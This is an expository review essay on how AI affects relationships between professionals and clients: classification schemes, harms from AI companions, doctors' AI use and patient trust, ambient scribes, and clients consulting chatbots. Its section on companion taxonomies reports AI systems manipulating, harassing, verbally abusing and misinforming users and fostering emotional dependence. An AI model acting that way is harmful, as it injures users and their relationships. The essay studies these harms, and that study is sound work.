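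*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that the moral effects of a technology also depend on the concepts people use to understand it. Ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, but the moral implications became clear only with the concept of brain death. If this is right, the effect of drafted replies may depend on whether patients think of them as dictation or as ghostwriting, and their view could change while the software stays the same.

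### From a pair to a group in medicine

Ranisch and Salloch apply these mechanisms to AI agents in medicine, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice. A single AI may turn the doctor-patient pair into a group of three, and several agents could create "polyadic" relationships, in which the AIs interact with one another as well as with the patient and the doctor.

They borrow a hypothetical case of a woman with pelvic pain. One agent acts as the general practitioner and reviews her symptoms and data from her wearable devices. Others cover surgery, radiology and pathology, coordinate her care, or give advice from her health insurer. The six agents, the doctor and the patient form a group of eight with 28 possible pairs, and only the doctor and the patient are a pair of two people. Counting the members therefore reveals little about how those two get on.

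Looking at who owns the agents may reveal more. They may come from the clinic, a scientific database or the insurer, and a coordinating agent may settle conflicts between them. The patient's advice could then depend on a conflict between two companies' software that neither she nor her doctor saw.

Ranisch and Salloch also expect the doctor's job to change. Patients may want doctors to explain and vouch for what the AI recommends, which would make doctors the system's representatives. Patients who are used to chatbots may expect doctors to be as polished and available, even when tired at the end of a shift. Because language models often sound too confident, a doctor who admits to being unsure may seem less competent. A personal health agent could also narrow the gap in knowledge between doctor and patient.

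Ranisch and Salloch call these predictions "informed speculation", and they had few real agent networks to draw on when they wrote in February 2026. Some of the predictions differ on who would gain power. AI may give patients more say, or it may take over authority from doctors. A scheme with a single entry for "power" would record both outcomes as the same effect, so the entry would at least have to state who gained power and who lost it.

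Whether such changes are acceptable depends on what medicine is for. Ranisch and Salloch suggest that if its purpose is health, groups of patients, doctors and AIs may be acceptable as long as results are at least as good as before. A relational classification would then serve mostly as an early warning of harm to health, since trust between doctor and patient would matter as a means to health. But a patient might value being known by the same doctor for fifteen years, apart from any effect on health.

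### When a relationship with an assistant is inappropriate

Manzini and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, ask when a user's relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate. They consider assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user over an extended period, so a relationship can develop even if the product was sold for productivity. They deliberately use a minimal standard, under which a relationship is appropriate if it is not inappropriate. Beyond that, users can decide what they want from an AI.

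The test uses four values from human relationships. Benefit means that a relationship's burdens should not consistently outweigh the good it does. Flourishing means room to grow as a person. Autonomy means acting on one's own motives, with enough information and without coercion. Care means a commitment to meeting the other's needs. Because the AI cannot feel concern, this commitment has to come largely from the developer. The risks correspond to these values: direct emotional or physical harm, fewer chances for personal growth, exploitation of emotional dependence, and practical dependence on a product whose maker is not committed to the user's needs.

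The resulting classification is close to pass or fail, and its consequences fall on developers. They should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them say they missed the user. They should also test for it and work out how to get meaningful consent over time, since most people accept the terms of service on the first day without reading them.

Manzini and colleagues consider relationships between people when they discuss "frictionless" relationships with AI. One Replika user was pleased that an AI companion had no family, children or friends to deal with. Someone who gets used to this may expect other people to be as easy to deal with, or may spend less time with them. Manzini and colleagues treat this as a risk to the user's own development. It also affects other people, such as a sister the user stops calling, but they apply the four values only to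 the user's relationship with the assistant.

More recently, *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes sorting these relationships into tiers with different rules. It objects that regulation currently treats a search engine and a companion chatbot the same way. In the lowest tier, where the AI is just a tool to the user, companies would have to disclose that the system learns from user behaviour and let users control how it adapts. In the third tier, for deep bonds, they would also have to follow a transition procedure before changing the AI's personality, and arrange clinical oversight if they offer the AI for therapy or companionship. The proposal also includes relational impact assessments.

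The tiers have clear consequences, but they would be a poor way to classify AI in the clinic. A patient has no deep bond with the software that drafts her doctor's replies, and may not know that it exists. The software would presumably be placed in the lowest tier, if this counted as a relationship at all, no matter how much it changed her relationship with the doctor.

### Taxonomies of harm from AI companions

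Researchers who study AI companions have gone furthest in classifying real conversations. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 Replika users posted on the app's largest Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. Just over 29% contained harmful behaviour by the AI. Users chose which moments to post and had more reason to share strange or upsetting ones, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often Replika behaves harmfully.

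Zhang and colleagues sort harmful AI behaviour into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and disinformation, and privacy violations. Relational transgressions are acts that would damage a human relationship, such as manipulation or infidelity. Zhang and colleagues also give the AI one of four roles: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. The role depends on how far the AI initiated the harmful exchange and how directly it took part, and it helps in deciding how much responsibility the AI bears. These roles are separate from social roles such as tutor or friend, so an AI tutor and an AI girlfriend could both be perpetrators.

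These categories describe what the AI does to the user, or helps the user do. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox et al., 2025) covers effects on other people more fully. It links traits of AI companions, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship, to harms to the user, the user's other relationships, and society. Damage to human relationships is therefore a separate category, although the links from trait to harm are hypotheses.

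*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which separates how a person relies on an AI from the harm that may result. One part lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as treating the AI as a real companion or letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified. The other lists 35 harms at the individual, dyadic (within a pair) and social levels.

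The researchers applied it to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. People can therefore rely on an AI for comfort without harm appearing in the transcript.

The dyadic level covers the user's relationships "with others or with the conversational AI", so it combines harms between people, which the older schemes have no category for, with harms between a person and an AI. A wife's lost trust in her husband and a user's attachment to a chatbot can both be dyadic harms. Nguyen and colleagues found 117 instances of harm, of which 33 were dyadic. Of those 33, 24 were labelled dependency or attachment, and only one was labelled displacement and one trust erosion. The social level had a single instance, a divorce.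 To count the harms between people, a researcher would have to go back to the conversations and check whether each dyadic harm concerned the user's relationship with another person or with the AI.

The method is more encouraging, because it gives better evidence than most risk taxonomies have that different people can use the categories in the same way. Annotators counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so a user merely telling the chatbot about a bad marriage did not count. Three to five people independently coded each conversation. For the harms common enough to check, median agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Thirteen of the 35 harms never turned up, so nobody knows whether annotators would agree on those.

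Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically, so that companies could step in gradually as worrying patterns developed. The models did well enough on 12. They failed completely on compulsive returning, which occurred once, and on users saying they didn't need to talk to anyone else, which occurred five times. The second bears most directly on other people. Five examples are too few to show that it is especially hard to detect, but a company that relied on these detectors today would miss it.

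A better detector would still have only the user's side of the relationship. If a man tells his AI companion that he and his wife have stopped talking, the transcript contains his account but not hers. He may not mention it at all. For the same reason, a patient's chats with an AI would be a poor record of how her relationship with her doctor changed.

### Which relationship each scheme classifies

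| Scheme | The AI's role | The user's tie to the AI | The tie between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earp and colleagues | Yes, by the human relationship it imitates | Yes, by four functions | Only as a side effect |
| Danaher and Sætra | No | Yes, if the technology becomes a partner | Yes, by what changes |
| Ranisch and Salloch | Partly, by its place in the group | Yes | Yes, for doctor and patient |
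| Manzini and colleagues | No, since one assistant may have many | Yes, as appropriate or not | Only as a side effect |
| *Alignment Is Not Enough* | No | Yes, in tiers | Not a basis for the tiers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, by its part in the harm | Yes, by what the AI does | No |
| Knox and colleagues | No | Yes, by harm | Yes, by harm |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes, by behaviour and harm | Partly, mixed with the tie to the AI |

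Danaher and Sætra's proposal comes closest to classifying the tie between people, and Ranisch and Salloch show that its mechanisms fit a professional relationship. The proposals by Knox and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues come next, but they cover only harms that start with somebody talking to an AI companion. Unlike Danaher and Sætra, Nguyen and colleagues have a codebook that several people have tried out on the same material. A codebook for Danaher and Sætra's three kinds of change would need evidence from both the professional and the client, including clients who never used the AI.

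## When the professional uses AI: effects on the client's trust

Patients may trust a doctor less after learning that the doctor uses AI, even if they never use it themselves and know of no mistake it has made. Researchers call this an AI-use penalty, and they have repeatedly found it in experiments with made-up doctors. They have mostly not found it in real consultations, but the AI there usually just takes notes, which patients may mind less than AI that suggests a diagnosis.

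### How news of the AI changes trust

A professional's use of AI can change a client's trust only if the client finds out about it, and many don't. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian hospital, and 12 of them were unsure whether AI had played any part in their diagnosis. The AI may make a patient's care better or worse, but a patient who never finds out about it has no new reason to trust the doctor more or less.

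A client who finds out draws conclusions about the professional's skill, effort or care, but AI use is an ambiguous sign of all three. It might suggest that a doctor needs help, can't be bothered or would rather not deal with patients, or that the doctor keeps up with the field and double-checks everything. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises work by Rae, who found that people trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but thought a writer who had used it was less qualified and had made less effort.

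How much the client's trust then changes probably depends on what else they know about the professional. Someone reading a doctor's billboard knows almost nothing else about the doctor, so one line about AI can affect their trust a lot. A patient of fifteen years can also judge the doctor by their past appointments.

### Four advertisements for a family doctor

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested the billboard case. They showed 1,276 US adults a fictitious advertisement for a family doctor, in one of four versions. One version left AI out. The others added that the doctor used AI for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment. Participants rated the doctor on five-point scales:

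| Advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every AI version scored significantly lower than the version without AI on all four ratings, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another. The result for administration is the strangest, because using AI for paperwork doesn't make a doctor worse at medicine, yet it lowered the trustworthiness rating by 0.22 points. Perhaps people took "AI" as a sign of an impersonal practice, or wondered why a doctor would mention paperwork in an advertisement.

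Reis and colleagues call the effects relatively small. For trustworthiness, the gaps were between 0.26 and 0.32 standard deviations. This means a random participant who saw an AI version would give a lower rating than a random participant who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The doctors who used AI still scored above the middle of the scale, so participants trusted them a little less but didn't distrust them.

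A follow-up, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result with a different comparison. In the study, 1,030 US adults rated doctors in advertisements who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm, with trustworthiness counted as one of seven parts of warmth. They were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors or follow their treatment plans, and more inclined to seek a second opinion.

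Unlike saying nothing about AI, promising never to use it is a selling point, so the gap may include a bonus for the abstainers as well as a penalty for the users. Reis and colleagues chose this comparison because people may assume anything about a doctor who doesn't mention AI. That is a problem for the 2025 result too. As more doctors use AI, people will increasingly assume that a doctor who doesn't mention it also uses it, and the gap between silence and disclosure could shrink even if nobody's opinion of AI improves.

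Participants under 45 penalised AI use more heavily on nearly every measure. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming, but it is a reason to doubt that the penalty will fade as younger patients replace older ones. Reis and colleagues suggest that people see AI use as "outsourcing" the doctor's judgement, but they did not test this explanation.

### What the AI does, and when the doctor looks at it

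Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, come closer to testing it. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined being the patient at four eye appointments. In one version, the doctor examined retinal images without AI. In another, AI highlighted features in the images and the doctor worked out what they meant. In a third, AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

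On a seven-point scale, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. The first two scores did not differ significantly. When AI suggested the diagnosis, participants also felt more strongly that the doctor would overlook their particular circumstances.

Oddly, using AI to mark up a retina did not lower trust in Germany, but using it for paperwork did in the United States. One difference is that the Germans read about a doctor examining them and reaching a decision, while the Americans were given only a slogan. The samples also differed, as the Germans were 25 years old on average and mostly women, and many were studying part-time alongside a job.

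A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor looked at the images and the output together, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted features. When the doctor judged the images first, the gap was 0.18 points and no longer significant. Participants' comments suggest this was because they worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. Many didn't mind the AI as long as the doctor had already reached a diagnosis, and several asked for doctors to work in that order.

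This is awkward for any scheme that sorts AI by its position in a relationship, because the two workflows differ only in the order of two steps. The doctor uses the same software in both, and the patient sees none of it in either. To predict the effect on trust, a relational classification would have to record that order and whether the patient knows about it.

It is less clear whether lower trust changes what patients do. In the first experiment, participants were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three versions. In the second, they were less willing when AI had suggested the diagnosis. The Americans were also less willing when the doctor used AI.

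### When the AI disagrees with the doctor

The people who imagined the eye appointments never learned whether the AI agreed with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a study, led by a team at Penn State, that varied this. In it, 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot instructed to play a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

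Participants found Dr. Alex's recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought Dr. Alex was lazier. The judgment of laziness is strange, since a doctor who offers a second opinion has done more than one who doesn't. Participants may have reasoned that a careful doctor would have noticed whatever CareBot noticed.

Both effects appeared only among the participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, who made up more than half of the total. Dr. Alex was a chatbot, so the result probably applies better to online consultations, where patients may not know who is typing, than to in-person ones.

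An AI is useful as a check only if it sometimes disagrees with the doctor, so a doctor who consults one openly will sometimes look worse as a result. Cheng Chen, the study's first author, suggests telling the patient that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author, suggests explaining why the AI might disagree, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not one. Sundar's approach seems better, because Chen's wording could leave the patient unaware of the disagreement.

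AI can also lower trust by exposing real mistakes. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) is about human advisers working with AI that corrects them. People in the study rated an adviser as less trustworthy after errors and were less likely to want the same adviser again. Such a loss of trust may be deserved, as when AI catches a lawyer's error before it harms the client.

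### Teachers and lawyers

Students also trust teachers less for using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading. According to *LLM or Human?*, the pair ran 13 experiments and traced the drop to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing the job in the proper way. Doubting legitimacy is different from doubting the professor's skill or effort. The drop was smaller among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy.

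The grading result doesn't show whether students would mind if the professor checked the AI's marks. Interviews suggest that checking matters a lot. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), a student accepted feedback in an AI's words if the teacher had read the work and applied the criteria, but rejected feedback that the teacher had pasted in unread. That was only one student, but *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports similar comments from a larger group. Some of them were happy to have AI mark practice work but wanted a person to check real grades. Staff on their course already did this for exams, which may have given the students the idea.

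The teachers in *Standard-Anchored Delegation* disagreed about whether to tell students when they use AI. One always would, saying students recognise AI writing anyway. Another expected students to dismiss AI feedback as useless, but would still disclose AI marking that followed criteria the teacher could explain. A third would tell older students but not younger ones. The teachers were guessing how students would react. The student in the study was more forgiving than the second teacher feared, but said that discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason to go to somebody else for help.

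The evidence on lawyers is weaker, because it comes from a poll rather than an experiment, and people are not very good at predicting their own choices. Censuswide's *The State of Client Trust in AI-Enabled Legal Services* asked consumers to imagine choosing between two similar law firms. Some 38% said they would be less likely to choose a firm that used AI, 30% said they would be more likely, and 31% said it would make no difference. The averages from the doctor experiments can hide this kind of split. An entry of "lowers clients' trust" would have the direction wrong for nearly a third of these consumers.

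### AI note-taking in real consultations

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* (Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, only six of which looked at AI that doctors or patients were actually using. Lower satisfaction appeared more often in simulated cases, and mainly concerned the process of care rather than the doctor.

The best real-world evidence is about ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers sat in on 169 consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore. With the scribe, clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation on average, up from 69.6%. Of 39 patients who answered a survey, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none said the technology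 made them uncomfortable. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which sessions to have observed, so these results are probably close to the best the tool can produce.

Dutch patients noticed less difference when their GPs began using an AI scribe. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, compared 535 consultations by 12 GPs before and after the GPs got the scribe. Patients' ratings of communication, their relationship with staff and the rest of the visit did not change significantly. In interviews, some patients described more eye contact and a stronger sense of trust, but most felt no difference, often because their GP had always paid attention. One GP made less small talk with the scribe running because digressions made its summaries worse. This is a small loss, but a classification based on effects on relationships should record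 it.

Larger surveys also show small benefits or none:

- Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, compared answers from 8,120 patients in Atlanta. Those whose doctor used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with the time they got, but there was no detectable difference on five other measures. With six measures, one result of this strength could easily be luck.
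- In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 82.0% of emergency patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used AI, against 76.6% otherwise. They were no more likely to recommend the department.
- *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no change in patient satisfaction at one medical group.
- In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, 70.1% of 2,202 patients at Stanford found the scribe helpful.

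These findings do not refute the advertisement experiments. Most of the Dutch patients did not notice the microphone, and some GPs usually skipped the explanation to save time, so many patients had nothing to react to. The patients had also met the doctor, unlike the people rating advertisements. The surveys mostly measured attention and satisfaction, and a patient can be satisfied with a visit and still trust the doctor slightly less.

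A better test would be to tell a random half of patients plainly about the scribe and then measure trust in the doctor. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) is a plan for a similar study, which compares patients' ratings of physicians randomly assigned a scribe with ratings of physicians who were not. The ratings cover listening, respect, clear explanations and time, but not trust.

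### Patients who see AI as the doctor's tool

Diagnostic AI is a harder case than note-taking. Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed 16 people with prostate cancer and 11 physicians about a planned AI system that would help interpret scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. One patient saw no reason for the doctor to mention it: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." The same patient said he doesn't ask a plumber which tools he uses either. Another wanted to be told, in order to know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

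Physicians were also divided. Some thought that telling patients about the AI was part of respecting their autonomy, and others feared that it would confuse or frighten patients, especially if the AI flagged harmless spots. In some places, the law may decide this for physicians, whatever patients prefer.

Nearly all of the 51 patients in the survey rated their past healthcare as good or very good, and most agreed that AI could improve diagnosis. Only 45% wanted it used in their own care, and another 45% were unsure. Among those who were unsure or unwilling, losing human connection was the most common serious worry, ahead of unclear responsibility for errors. So even people who trust their doctors and think the AI would work may hesitate to have it used in their care. However, like the experiments, which asked participants to imagine a doctor, the survey relied on an imagined situation, because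 the patients were asked about a tool they had to imagine.

### If AI knows more than the doctor

Hatherley expects AI to reduce trust by far more than a fraction of a point on a survey. The argument starts from the view that people can rely on AI but not trust it, because an AI has no goodwill towards anyone and it makes no sense to blame it if its wrong diagnosis kills a patient.

Hatherley then argues that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors ought to defer to it, since much of its benefit would come from correcting them. Patients would then depend on the AI's judgement instead of the doctor's, even though only the doctor can be trusted. Hatherley exempts AI that remains a tool like a stethoscope, because the patient still trusts the doctor's interpretation.

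The German experiments fit this distinction well. Trust held up when AI highlighted features for the doctor to interpret, fell when AI offered the diagnosis, and mostly recovered when the doctor judged first. The scribe trials provide little evidence about it, because a scribe leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

One reply is that doctors have always deferred to others. A GP who sends off a biopsy accepts the pathologist's answer, and patients don't trust the GP less for it. They trust the GP to order the right test, explain the result, admit doubt and be there if something goes wrong. AI could take over the diagnosis while the GP still did all of these things. The Belgian patients seem to want this arrangement, and one of them said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

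Hatherley could answer that a pathologist is a person with duties, so the GP is passing the patient on to someone who can also be trusted. With AI, the doctor may have to vouch for a system that neither doctor nor patient can check. The Belgian physicians complained that they expected to be held responsible for software whose design they did not control.

The reply still seems strong enough to block the conclusion that trust in the doctor must shrink overall, but it does not show that nothing is lost. A patient who used to trust the doctor's diagnosis would now merely rely on the AI's, and might never notice the change. Surveys can't settle that part of the argument, because they measure how much trust patients report, while Hatherley's claim is about what patients can properly trust. The German and American experiments also weren't designed to test the case that worries Hatherley most, in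 which patients know that the AI is better than their doctor.

### Whether AI gives patients more time

The physician Eric Topol expects AI to improve the relationship by taking over clerical work, which would give doctors more time to talk with patients and restore medicine's human touch. Robert Sparrow and Hatherley doubted in 2020 that AI would free time for patients. A clinic that earns money from each visit has a financial reason to fill the saved time with more visits. In the 2023 thesis *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley argues that AI is more likely to harm trust, care and communication than to restore them.

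So far, AI saves little time for anyone to dispute. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with having no scribe, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Doctors may also overestimate the savings. At UCSF, 86.5% of physicians thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the measured savings were modest and only loosely related to what they reported. Some radiologists in the Belgian interviews said AI saved them no time because they still had to read every scan.

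Clinicians spend some of the saved time on extra patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports an increase of half a visit a week. Clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw one more patient a week, according to TechTarget. At that rate, a clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week would save about 82 minutes, and a 25-minute visit would take about 30% of that. The other 70% could have gone to patients, other work or getting home on time.

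The time saved does not seem to have gone into longer consultations. Visit length did not change significantly in Singapore or the Netherlands, though average visits in both were slightly shorter. One Dutch GP used the extra time to deal with more complaints in a single appointment, which patients might well appreciate, and others caught up on running the practice.

So far, Sparrow and Hatherley look right about the minutes. Topol could reply that attention is what matters, and the Singapore clinicians did look at their patients more, but average eye contact rose only from about 8.0 minutes per visit to about 8.4, or some 24 seconds. The effect on doctors supports Topol more strongly. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians with a scribe spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation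 and felt less exhausted and less detached from other people. A less exhausted doctor may be kinder in the same 11 minutes, although the patient surveys have shown little evidence of that so far.

The trials may also have come too early to test the economic worry. The Dutch GPs used the scribe for two days each, and the randomised trial of Nabla and DAX Copilot lasted two months, with appointment lengths set before anyone knew what a scribe could do. If a clinic cuts its standard appointment from 15 minutes to 12 once all its doctors have a scribe, patients will lose more time than these trials could have detected.

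## When the client uses AI: second opinions, concealment and suspicion

A patient's use of AI, unlike a doctor's, can change the patient's trust in the doctor even if the other person never learns of it, because the patient compares the AI's opinion with the doctor's. Hidden use can also mislead the professional. This matters most in schools, where a teacher relies on a student's work to find out what the student knows.

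### A second opinion that agrees, explains or contradicts

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% of Americans use chatbots for at least one of the eight health-related reasons it asked about. Between 20% and 25% of adults gave reasons such as understanding lab results or learning more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 18% wanted information they were uncomfortable talking about.

People consult AI both before and after seeing a doctor. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults from late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past month, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% for research afterwards. In an early 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, 41% of people who used AI for health information had uploaded material such as test results or doctors'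 notes.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults, two-thirds of them aged 25 or under, about what happened when they took health information from AI to a doctor. Most said that AI had strengthened their trust in doctors or left it unchanged.

One patient had stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. The patient got the same explanation, recent meals, from both the AI and the doctor, and trusted the doctor more afterward. Other patients used AI after a rushed consultation to work out why the doctor had ordered a test or prescribed a drug. After reading the explanation, some stopped suspecting that the doctor was selling them unnecessary treatment.

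A third patient had a radiating pain that the AI thought could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the patient trusted the first doctor less from then on. That loss of trust seems reasonable given the evidence, although a careful doctor might well have ordered the same examination. The patient still trusted medicine, because another doctor had settled the question.

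AI can also change what a patient dares to ask for. A patient with gum disease learned from an AI that irrigation might help. The next day, a dentist recommended extraction. The patient was afraid of extraction and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The interview can't show whether irrigation was the better treatment, but the patient gained some say in the decision, much as car buyers did once they could compare dealers by phone.

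### Why satisfied AI users trust their doctors more

Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 other Chinese adults to see whether the pattern held more widely. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated statements about how good the AI's help had been, how actively they took part in consultations, and how much they trusted physicians' competence, honesty and goodwill.

People who rated the AI one point higher scored 0.62 points higher on participation and 0.48 points higher on trust in physicians. Ding and Wang split the 0.48 into three parts. A one-point higher rating of the AI was associated with 0.65 points more understanding of the doctor's diagnosis, and each point of understanding was associated with 0.20 points more trust, which gives 0.13 when multiplied. The same calculation for agreement between the AI and the doctor gives 0.10. Understanding and agreement do not account for the remaining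 0.25.

We can't tell from this survey whether AI raises trust in doctors, because everyone in it had used AI. It only compares satisfied users with dissatisfied ones. If AI had lowered everybody's trust, by a little among those who found it helpful and by a lot among those who didn't, the survey would have produced the same positive numbers.

The data also come from a single moment, so trust in doctors may have come first. A patient who already trusts her doctor will probably think well of a chatbot that agrees with him. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, found that patients checked the chatbot against their physicians and trusted it more when the answers overlapped and less when they conflicted. If most people judge AI by whether it agrees with their doctor, their trust in AI partly reflects their trust in the doctor.

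The AI consultation and the medical visit also did not have to concern the same illness. Someone could have asked a chatbot about a rash in October and seen a doctor about a knee in December, so answers about whether the AI "matched" the doctor may be general impressions. The analysis did not adjust for age, health or a habit of giving everything high marks, any of which could make the ratings correlate. Ding and Wang accept that their results are associations and call for experiments and studies that follow patients over time.

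The Gallup figures have a similar problem. Of people who had used AI for health information, 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. That is plausible, but it is their own judgment of AI's effect. Among recent users, 21% had turned to AI because a provider had once dismissed or ignored them, so their low trust came before the AI. A simple comparison of users and non-users could therefore make AI look harmful to trust even if it had no effect.

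### Who believes the AI when the two disagree

An experiment can avoid these problems. The best one available is *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the study in which a chatbot played a therapist called "Dr. Alex". It concerns a doctor who consults an AI in front of the patient. The paper reports that when the AI assistant disagreed with Dr. Alex, the added uncertainty reduced participants' trust in the doctor.

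Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that agreement made the doctor seem lazier, whereas the university's press release linked that impression to disagreement. The abstract's version is easier to understand, since a doctor whose assistant merely repeats the advice may look as if the assistant could have done the job.

Disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans, according to Tutella. These people are presumably also more likely to ask a chatbot at home, where the doctor can't explain a disagreement unless the patient brings it up. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of a private second opinion, though it may also overstate it, because a patient at home can ignore an answer she doesn't like.

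In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly told 1,502 US adults that advice to a fictional patient came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The advice covered cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing. Participants found it more credible when they were told it came from the human nurse. For cholesterol and chest pain, whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its stated source, and sometimes more.

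People who were sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. Landrum and colleagues conclude that AI may redistribute trust in health advice rather than erode it evenly. This suggests that a second opinion from AI is most likely to compete with the doctor when the patient's trust is already weak. An average across all patients could hide this effect, because most patients trust their doctor and would hear the AI confirm what they already believed.

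Contradiction does not seem rare, either. In a Polish survey described below, half of the 880 people who had used AI for health purposes said they had questioned a physician's diagnosis or recommendations afterwards. Ding and Wang's interviewees usually handled smaller differences by asking for clarification or seeing another physician. Patients can question a doctor they trust, and how the doctor replies probably matters more than the fact that they asked.

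### Clients who bring AI advice to lawyers

Lawyers mostly describe cases where AI contradicts their advice. In *When Clients Bring Their Own AI*, Ritchie (2026) recounts that twice in one week a client put Ritchie's advice into the free version of ChatGPT and came back asking about all the issues it had raised. Apart from the confidentiality concern, this put Ritchie in an awkward position. The list sounded confident, and explaining everything wrong with it seemed a waste of time. But a lawyer who dismisses the list may look evasive, and one who answers it point by point has to charge the client for the work or do it for free.

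Other clients consult AI before they meet a lawyer. According to a column in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026), they arrive with expectations already formed and interpret the lawyer's advice in light of them. They become upset when told that the AI's answer doesn't fit their case, especially if the lawyer gets defensive. The column is sympathetic to these clients, most of whom have little experience of lawyers and are trying to make sense of their situation.

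Injury claimants ask chatbots what their cases are worth, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (2025). This could sour a client's relationship with their lawyer. If a chatbot estimates $200,000 and the lawyer negotiates a good settlement of $80,000, the client may believe the lawyer lost them $120,000.

Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, have the same complaint. One interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that clients bring in things from ChatGPT "and then we have to try to talk them out of that". These clients usually can't choose their lawyer, so a chatbot may be the only second opinion they can get, and some of them may be right to want one.

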